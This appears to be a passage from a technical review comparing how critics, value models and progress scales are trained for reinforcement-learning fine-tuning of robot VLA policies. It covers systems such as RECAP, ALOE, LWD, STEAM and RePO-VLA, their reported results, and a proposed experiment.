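The researchers describe low entropy as confidence, which can mislead because the distribution covers the critic's scores for different recorded actions, not the possible outcomes of one action or the critic's possible errors. If every recorded action in a state has the same score, the entropy is zero, even if each action is equally likely to succeed or fail, or if all the scores are wrong by the same amount.

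For long tasks, Wang, Li and colleagues first trained with targets that look ten chunks ahead, so that the reward from a rare success reaches earlier steps faster. With live data, they found these targets less effective and went back to looking one chunk ahead. They suggest that a ten-second window often starts with the robot in control and ends with an operator in control. ALOE's longest target also covers more than one plan, but its 50 steps last only about a second.

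### A policy update that leaves the recordings

LWD anchors its critic but not its policy. ALOE does the reverse.

| System | What follows the recorded action in the critic's target | How the critic changes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | The rest of the recorded episode | Labels recorded actions |
| ALOE | Actions sampled from the current policy | Weights recorded actions |
| RAPolicy | The better recorded actions (expectile) | Weights recorded actions |
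| LWD | The better recorded actions (quantile) | Pushes generated actions towards higher scores |

LWD asks in which direction a small change to a generated action would raise the critic's score. Passing that direction back through all the steps by which a flow-matching VLA turns noise into movement is expensive and unstable. Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM) avoids this by converting it into a separate correction for each step, which the network learns by ordinary regression. The intended result is

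$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen imitation policy. The policy can thus discover movements that nobody recorded, but it follows the critic's slope in places where the critic has little data. The frozen policy limits the damage. Wang, Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2, and the values run from about 0 to 1, so if the formula applies literally, even a chunk certain to succeed gains a factor of only 1.65 over one certain to fail.

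Other results suggest this kind of limit matters. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) reports that picking the highest-scored of many sampled actions can exploit the critic's errors, even when all the actions come from the original policy, because the critic is reliable only where its rollout data is dense. It also reports that a model with 5.5 billion parameters performed well below its starting level after fine-tuning with QAM, given the same training time as the paper's own method. LWD's success with QAM may depend on its 652.5 hours of prior data and on the fact that, once the robots are running, it updates only the part of the VLA that generates movements.

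### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang, Li and colleagues tested LWD with 16 two-armed robots. Four tasks involved restocking a grocery store, and the other four took three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. Online training lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data.

The final policy averaged 0.95 across the eight tasks, compared with 0.76 for imitation and 0.85 for both RECAP and HG-DAgger. This is the "95% success rate" in the paper's summary, but it combines two measures. The score for the grocery tasks is the share of attempts that fully succeeded, which averaged about 99%. The score for the long tasks gives credit for each sub-step, with half a point for an imperfect or repeated one, and averaged 0.91. For a task with six sub-steps, 0.91 could mean that 9% of attempts failed every sub-step or that 54% failed one.

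RECAP had more fresh data than LWD, from two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. But it used one advantage threshold for all eight tasks, whereas Amin and colleagues set one per task. A second of work changes the expected outcome more on a short task than on a long one, so a shared threshold could leave long tasks with few positive labels. The shared threshold can't fully explain RECAP's results, though, because RECAP improved on imitation for tea and juice but hardly at all for cocktails and shoes.

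In a narrower comparison, replacing the distributional value model with the kind of expectile RAPolicy uses lowered the average from 0.88 to 0.84 before online training and from 0.95 to 0.88 after it. However, LWD with a constant $\tau$ also averaged 0.84 before online training. On that evidence, the gain at that stage came from adjusting $\tau$ to the state, and predicting a distribution mattered mainly because it made the adjustment possible. Both versions learn from recorded actions, so the comparison doesn't test whether learning from sampled actions would be better.

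Wang, Li and colleagues do not report the critic's error. They plot its predictions for one successful and one failed attempt at brewing tea. In the success, the most likely value rises from about 0.4 to 1.0. In the failure, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and levels off. The rising curve is weak evidence that the critic can judge progress, because a critic that only counted down the time would produce a similar one. With a discount of 0.9999 per step at 30 steps per second, a certain success five minutes away has a value of 0.41. The flat curve is stronger evidence, because such a critic's predictions would have kept rising. The entropy of the critic's predictions also fell during training, but the critic could become more certain without becoming more accurate.

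### Which results really conflict?

ALOE learned well with sampled actions and RAPolicy's altered version did not, but much of this difference may come from how fast their policies change. ALOE's policy stays fixed for 10,000 critic updates, so the critic has time to converge. RAPolicy changes its policy after every 20 critic updates, which also changes the values the critic should predict.

Training without fresh data is another case. In *Q-VGM* (2026), targets from the current policy gave 82.0% success and highly unstable training on a fixed set of simulated rollouts. If the critic overrates a new movement in that setting, no later rollout can expose the mistake, whereas ALOE's robot tries the policy after every round. *Q-VGM*'s method uses one kind of target for the fixed data and another once the robot collects its own data, which fits this explanation.

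*QPILOTS* (2026) gives mixed evidence on anchored targets. It compares four ways of training a critic during live learning on one simulated task. Bootstrapping from the next recorded action gave the best result, 90%. Learning was slower with Monte Carlo targets. A critic that bootstrapped from a fast copy of the current policy was unstable, which is consistent with RAPolicy's argument, but so was implicit Q-learning, which RAPolicy and LWD both build on. Results from one task aren't conclusive, but they suggest that avoiding sampled actions isn't enough to make training stable.

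The evidence on whether critics should predict distributions of returns also appears to conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that critics that do so scaled poorly to many tasks, perhaps because returns vary so much between tasks, and that bootstrapped targets with plain regression worked best. LWD's $Q$-function also uses bootstrapped targets and plain regression, and only its value model predicts a distribution. LWD's rewards are 0 or 1 on every task, which keeps returns on a common scale. The two results are compatible if a distribution helps to choose the target but not to learn $Q$.

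### An experiment to decide between them

A simulator would allow a direct test. Li and colleagues already restore saved states in theirs and start every training method from the same checkpoint. Researchers could compare critics in the same way, by training four of them for one policy on one mixed dataset. The critics would share the same inputs, network and number of updates, and differ only in what follows the recorded chunk: the observed return, the next recorded action, an expectile of recorded actions, or a sample from the current policy.

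To find the right answers, they would restore 200 unseen states and let the current policy finish from each state 100 times after a chosen action chunk and 100 times without it. This would take 40,000 rollouts, four times the number that Kripner and Straka simulated for one round. Each success rate would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The chunks should include both recorded actions and new ones from the current policy, with separate results for the two kinds.

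If ALOE's argument is right, critics that judge the recorded behaviour should be most wrong in states where the policy has recently improved. If RAPolicy's is right, a critic that judges the current policy should be most wrong about states that lead to actions the data covers poorly. Both could be true of the same dataset, and the better target would then depend on which states are more common.

The test should also compare the signs of the predicted and true advantages. A critic trained with an expectile should overestimate the current policy's returns even when it works as intended, so judging it by calibration alone would make it look worse than it is. Training a policy from each critic with the same update rule would show whether the optimism helps. If the expectile critic produced the better policy despite larger errors, RAPolicy's gains would come from the critic's optimism rather than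 its accuracy.

The last variable is how often the policy changes. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a new policy after every 20 critic updates and after every 10,000. If sampled actions failed only when the policy changed every 20 updates, the results of ALOE and RAPolicy would no longer conflict.

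## Can a critic's scale be fixed so that it does not shift with the policy?

RECAP's critic predicts how many steps the robot still needs, so the correct prediction changes whenever the robot gets faster. Several groups instead measure progress against a reference that stays fixed between rounds, such as the demonstrators' pace or the stages of the task. A score of 0.6 could then mean the same thing in round five as in round one, but it would no longer estimate the current policy's return.

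### A predictor frozen before practice

The idea predates RECAP. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained a vision-language model on demonstrations to output actions and to predict how many steps remain until a goal $g$. The robot then practised alone, and its reward for each step was the drop in the predicted number of steps $d$:

$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

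If the prediction falls from 40 to 37 in one step, the reward is 3. A separate, frozen copy of the model computes the rewards throughout practice while the policy changes. If there is no other success signal, the same copy also ends the episode once its prediction is close to zero.

The step counts come from demonstrations, so $-d$ is the demonstrators' value function and the predictor is a stale critic by design. It still helped. On a real robot that pushes blocks around a table, success rose from about 63% to about 87%, with only about 3% more episodes of that task. In a toy navigation problem, the demonstrations made five detours before reaching the goal, and practice brought the policy close to the direct route, so a critic trained on slow demonstrations can evidently help a policy outperform them.

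However, success rates could fall if practice continued after they had peaked. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the policy over-optimised the reward, but they do not establish the cause. Freezing the predictor could contribute, because its errors remain uncorrected and the policy can learn to exploit them. If the predictor mistakes an unfinished scene for a nearly finished one, the policy earns a large reward for reaching that scene, and the episode may also end as a success.

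### An expert's clock

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *STEAM*, skip the value function and predict the advantage directly. Their predictor sees two frames from an expert demonstration and estimates how far apart they are in time. For frames $i$ and $j$ of a demonstration of length $L$, the target is

$$\tilde{\Delta} = (j - i)\,\frac{L_{\max}}{L}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest demonstration. If that is 1,000 frames, two frames 32 apart in an 800-frame demonstration have a target of 40. The faster demonstrator covered in 32 frames what the slowest would cover in 40. Reversed pairs have negative targets, which teach the predictor what going backwards looks like without any failed demonstrations.

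To score a rollout, the predictor compares each frame with the one 32 frames (1.6 seconds) later. Subtracting 32 from its estimate gives the usual advantage formula, with an expert who needs $L_{\max}$ steps as the reference policy:

$$A = V_{\text{ref}}(s_{t+32}) - V_{\text{ref}}(s_t) - 32$$

The estimate of 40 therefore becomes an advantage of +8. SimPT had to smooth its critic's predictions before subtracting one from another, whereas STEAM estimates the difference in one step. Like ALOE, STEAM guards against overestimates by taking the lowest of several scores, in its case from three separately trained predictors. On towel folding, the policy succeeded in 72.7% of trials with one predictor, 92.3% with three and 90.9% with five.

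The reference expert never changes, so scores from different rounds are comparable. A rising average would mean the robot was getting closer to the experts' pace. RECAP's advantages can't measure this progress, because a critic that fits the current policy gives that policy's actions an average advantage of zero in every round.

But a fixed reference also makes the problem of uneven speed permanent. Liu and colleagues label the top 30% of non-expert frames positive. If a robot reaches for a towel as fast as the experts but folds it half as fast, most of those labels could go to reaching, although the robot needs to improve its folding. Refitting an ordinary critic on fresh rollouts would correct this, but STEAM keeps the same experts in every round.

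The scale may also have a ceiling. Liu and colleagues clip the target at a fixed bound. They list a maximum offset of 32 frames but no separate value for this bound. If the bound is also 32, the highest score corresponds roughly to the experts' pace, and any faster movement gets the same score. Their plots fit this reading, since expert frames cluster near the maximum of 1 and a rollout at about half the experts' pace mostly scores between 0.2 and 0.6.

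### Scales that still depend on speed

*ValueFormer* presents its critic as an alternative to counting steps, with values indexed by task stage. Its robot makes a sandwich in six stages. But the target for a successful attempt still depends on how much time is left:

$$v_k = 0.99^{\,N-1-k}$$

where $k$ numbers the frames, sampled twice a second, and $N$ is their total. The first frame of a typical 73-second attempt has a target of 0.23. If the robot becomes a quarter faster, the attempt takes 55 seconds and the same first frame has a target of 0.33. The stage matters only in failed attempts, where it determines when the value starts to fall. A critic trained on this target therefore becomes outdated as the policy speeds up, just as RECAP's does. Refitting it would at least be cheap, because the trainable part has only 3.5 million parameters and trains in three minutes.

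*DistAL* holds the reward fixed rather than the critic. It compares each camera image with the original VLA's training images, using features from that VLA's image encoder. The reward is the negative of the average distance to the ten most similar training images, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. A failed episode also gets RECAP's large penalty, so that the robot can't earn a high return by staying in familiar positions without finishing the task. An ordinary Monte Carlo critic then learns to predict the sum of these rewards.

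Since the rewards add up over the episode, the return still depends on speed. At an average reward of −0.3 per step, a successful attempt returns −120 if it takes 400 steps and −90 if it takes 300. The distances stay comparable from round to round, but the values the critic should predict change with the policy. DistAL adds information about the quality of each moment. An insecure grasp may look unlike the demonstrations and lower the reward immediately, even if the object doesn't fall until later.

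### How much is a failed attempt worth?

In *ValueFormer*, a failed attempt follows the same value curve as a successful one until the stage that went wrong, and from then on its value shrinks by 1% per sampled frame. The paper's rationale is that nothing visible distinguishes a failed attempt from a successful one before the mistake. A sandwich that fails at the lettuce, the fifth ingredient, peaks at 0.64. Its value then falls by the same factor by which it would have risen in a success, so the final frame has a value of 0.64² ≈ 0.41. That is higher than the 0.23 at the start of a successful attempt. This makes sense as a measure of how much of the sandwich has been made, but it would be badly wrong as a probability of success, because the attempt has already failed.

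Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, lower the value of a failed attempt from its first frame:

$$v_t = V(\tau_{\text{fail}})\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^{3}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the attempt and $V(\tau_{\text{fail}})$ is the whole attempt's score, based on its similarity to successful ones. Suppose a failed attempt to fold a towel scores 0.8. Its label is 0.8 at the start, 0.8 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.34 after a quarter of the time, 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.10 at the halfway point and about 0.01 after three quarters. The formula uses the fraction of time elapsed, so making the attempt uniformly faster doesn't change the labels.

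The similarity score comes from a frozen video encoder and a frozen text encoder, with small trainable layers on top. Those layers are trained only on successful attempts. Their target at each moment is the fraction of the attempt that has elapsed, which again removes the effect of speed.

The two schemes label good work differently when the attempt later fails. If the robot folds the first half of the towel perfectly and drops it near the end, the first half would keep its full value under *ValueFormer*'s rule, but under RePO-VLA's the label would already have fallen to 0.10 by halfway. RePO-VLA gives every frame of a successful attempt 1.0, including any fumbles. When an attempt contains a marked recovery, the part before the recovery gets 0 and the recovery itself gets 1.0. The policy receives this label as an input, which is always set to 1.0 when the policy runs.

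The exponent of 3 is an empirical choice. On towel folding, exponents of 1, 3 and 10 gave success rates of 40%, 70% and 40%. The halfway label in the example would be 0.40 with an exponent of 1 and below 0.001 with an exponent of 10. Liufu and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between two risks, imitating the actions that led to failure and discarding the useful start.

### Results against RECAP

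Three of the four recent systems are compared with some version of RECAP. The fourth, *ValueFormer*, is compared with imitation that gives extra weight to human takeovers.

| System and test | Baseline | Baseline success | System's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM, average of four real tasks | RECAP | 49.6% | 83.5% |
| DistAL, unplugging an ethernet cable | RECAP-style reward | 72% | 87% |
| DistAL, removing a pen lid | RECAP-style reward | 48% | 52% |
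| DistAL, simulated benchmarks | RECAP-style reward | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| RePO-VLA, two real tasks, undisturbed | RECAP without live rounds | 75% | 70% |
| RePO-VLA, the same tasks, disturbed | RECAP without live rounds | 60% | 65% |
| ValueFormer, sandwiches | Weighted imitation | 70% | 85% |

STEAM has the largest gap. For towel folding, Liu and colleagues used 240 demonstrations, 125 autonomous rollouts and 20 episodes with corrections. Every method labeled the same data and trained the same kind of policy once. The tests were probably small, since 92.3% is 12 of 13 and 72.7% is 8 of 11, but STEAM did best on all four tasks.

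The fixed clock alone probably doesn't explain that gap. Another baseline, TimeRewarder, also learns time offsets from expert demonstrations, but it uses them as rewards and then fits a value model, as RECAP does. It averaged 58.8%, much closer to RECAP than to STEAM. On towel folding it reached 53.3%, compared with 72.7% for a single STEAM predictor. Liu and colleagues attribute STEAM's advantage to skipping the value model, which is hard to fit when attempts contain many stalls and retries. If they are right, most of STEAM's gain comes from skipping that model, and less from its fixed scale.

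*DistAL* is a cleaner comparison because it changes only the reward. Its policies trained on 50 demonstrations and 50 rollouts per real task. With 50 test rollouts per policy, the 15-point gain on the ethernet cable is about two standard errors, and the researchers call the pen-lid result a tie. In simulation, most of the improvement over the original policy's 75.1% came from advantage conditioning itself. Both rewards also lowered the policy's score on changed scene layouts from 77.8% to 64.0%.

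RePO-VLA and RECAP are also tied. Each average covers 20 trials, so a difference of five points is one trial. Liufu and colleagues used RLinf's reproduction of RECAP and gave both methods the same amount of recovery data. They collected RePO-VLA's data by deliberately causing mistakes, and RECAP's from ordinary rollouts, which had fewer severe failures. A more controlled test compared training with and without RePO-VLA's value labels, using the same data and starting policy. On towel folding with a disturbance, success was 70% with the labels and 20% without, in ten trials each. This supports labelling mixed data by quality, but it doesn't show that RePO-VLA's scale is better than a refitted critic.

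*ValueFormer* used 134 episodes with takeovers and tested two ways of applying the critic's output. One version ignored autonomous frames that the critic marked as failing. The other kept the size of the advantage, which RECAP discards, and gave each autonomous frame a weight of $e^{A/0.3}$, within limits. Both versions succeeded on 17 of 20 sandwiches and the baseline on 14, a difference well within chance. The clearest change was that the robot stopped picking up ingredients it had already placed, a mistake the baseline made four times. In a smooth success, the size of the advantage hardly matters. The advantage covers 50 frames, and if those are camera frames at 30 per second, the success curve gives advantages of about 0.01 to 0.03 and weights of 1.03 to 1.12. Larger differences in weight arise mainly around takeovers, where the training target dips sharply.

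### Do the scores recognise failures?

To test their advantage scores directly, Liu and colleagues added up the scores in each of 30 successful and 30 failed episodes and used a clustering algorithm to divide the totals into two groups. The algorithm put 56 of the 60 episodes in the right group using STEAM's totals and 36 using RECAP's. Liu and colleagues also compared frames from shortly before a human takeover with frames from ten seconds after it. The later frame had the higher score 78.8% of the time with STEAM and 48.3% with RECAP, which is no better than guessing.

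This test may favour STEAM. Its predictors trained only on demonstrations, so the rollouts were new to them, while RECAP's value model trained on rollouts too. The takeover test used 20 correction episodes, the same number as the towel-folding dataset contains, so the value model may have trained on the test episodes. If it had memorised them, it would score near chance. Operators also recorded the corrections through the same interface as the demonstrations, so part of STEAM's score may come from recognising human movement.

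*ValueFormer* also uses its critic to alert an operator during a run. The smooth value changes too slowly for this, so a second output predicts whether the current frame belongs to a mistake. The researchers trained it on hand-marked mistakes and then added the periods of human takeover. On 24 held-out episodes, average precision (a summary of how many alerts are right and how many mistakes they catch) rose from 0.38 to 0.82. The system flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, typically 2.4 seconds earlier, and falsely flagged 5% of normal frames. These figures measure how well the alerts match operator interventions, not an independent record of failures. A good alarm also doesn't establish that the value used for training is accurate. In one example the robot skipped the lettuce, and the alert output rose to 1.00 while the smooth value barely changed.

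*DistAL* reports a test of its reward but not of its critic. The distance to the training images, averaged over a rollout, separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC was 0.67 for single frames and only 0.56 for the pen lid, where the robot grips the lid correctly but then slips, and the cameras hardly show the slip.

Progress models can also misjudge failures. Liufu and colleagues ran SARM, a reward model that estimates progress by stage, on new recordings of failures and recoveries. Its estimates followed the general order of the task but sometimes rose after a physical failure. Weighting training data with SARM raised success at undisturbed towel folding from 20% to 50% but left success under disturbance at 20%. Liufu and colleagues show RePO-VLA's own value model only in plotted episodes.

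*ProgressCompass* (2026) traces many such errors to missing context. Fixing the scale doesn't help if the critic can't tell how much of the task the robot has completed. Five progress models gave estimates far from the true progress when they had to work out the current step from the images, and telling them the step cut the error by about four fifths. When a task requires eight identical presses, for example, the images after each press look almost the same, and the predictions are almost the same too.

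*Robometer* (2026) detects failures from falling or stagnating progress, and its examples include dropped objects, spills and stalled robots. But in Liu and colleagues' test, advantages computed from its scores sorted 75% of episodes correctly and did no better than chance around takeovers. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a progress model on events within a recording. The model learns that progress must be lower just after a drop than before it and must rise again after a recovery, which holds however fast the robot moves.

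### Progress is not the chance of success

A robot can make visible progress while its chance of success falls. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a connector slightly out of line with its socket. Pushing it forward looks like progress but risks jamming it, while pulling back to realign it looks like a setback but makes success more likely. The right choice also depends on the policy. Pushing can be a reasonable choice for a robot that has learned to free jammed connectors, but a fixed progress score would stay the same after the robot learned this.

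The other concern is that a critic may undervalue unfamiliar strategies. STEAM's rule of taking the lowest score can penalise a good movement that no expert tried, just as ALOE's can penalise a newly learned recovery. Liu and colleagues accept that the rule may miss some good frames. *DistAL* likewise warns that its reward may penalise a new but successful recovery because it looks unlike the training data. Neither STEAM nor *DistAL* measures how often this happens. Both trained for a single round, so their policies had little chance to develop new strategies.

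The best evidence that a fixed scale can reward something new comes from Ghasemipour and colleagues. They replaced the blocks on the table with a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the frozen predictor had seen. A careless push makes a banana spin instead of moving it forward. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips. The predictor could presumably reward this because the banana's distance from its target was visible however the robot pushed it. The result may not carry over to a new way of folding a shirt, where the intermediate shapes would also be unfamiliar. Ghasemipour and colleagues name failures outside the demonstration data as a key challenge for such reward models.

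Tan and colleagues avoid choosing between the two quantities by predicting both. One output estimates progress from what the robot has done so far. The other estimates the risk that the attempt will fail if the robot executes a given action chunk and the current policy $\pi_k$ then continues:

$$f_k = \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{history, action chunk, task, time left};\ \pi_k)$$

The subscript $k$ is the round number. After each round, recent outcomes update the risk estimate, while the progress estimate continues to rely on older recordings. Both estimates feed into the reward, and a separate critic learns from that reward.

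The risk output still has to stay accurate as the policy changes. On simulated tasks absent from its training, it separated failed from successful rollouts with an AUC of 0.82, or 0.69 using only the first half of each rollout. These figures measure how well it ranks rollouts by risk. Tan and colleagues adjust the risk scores using separate local data, but state that their tests don't establish whether the probabilities stay calibrated after the policy changes.
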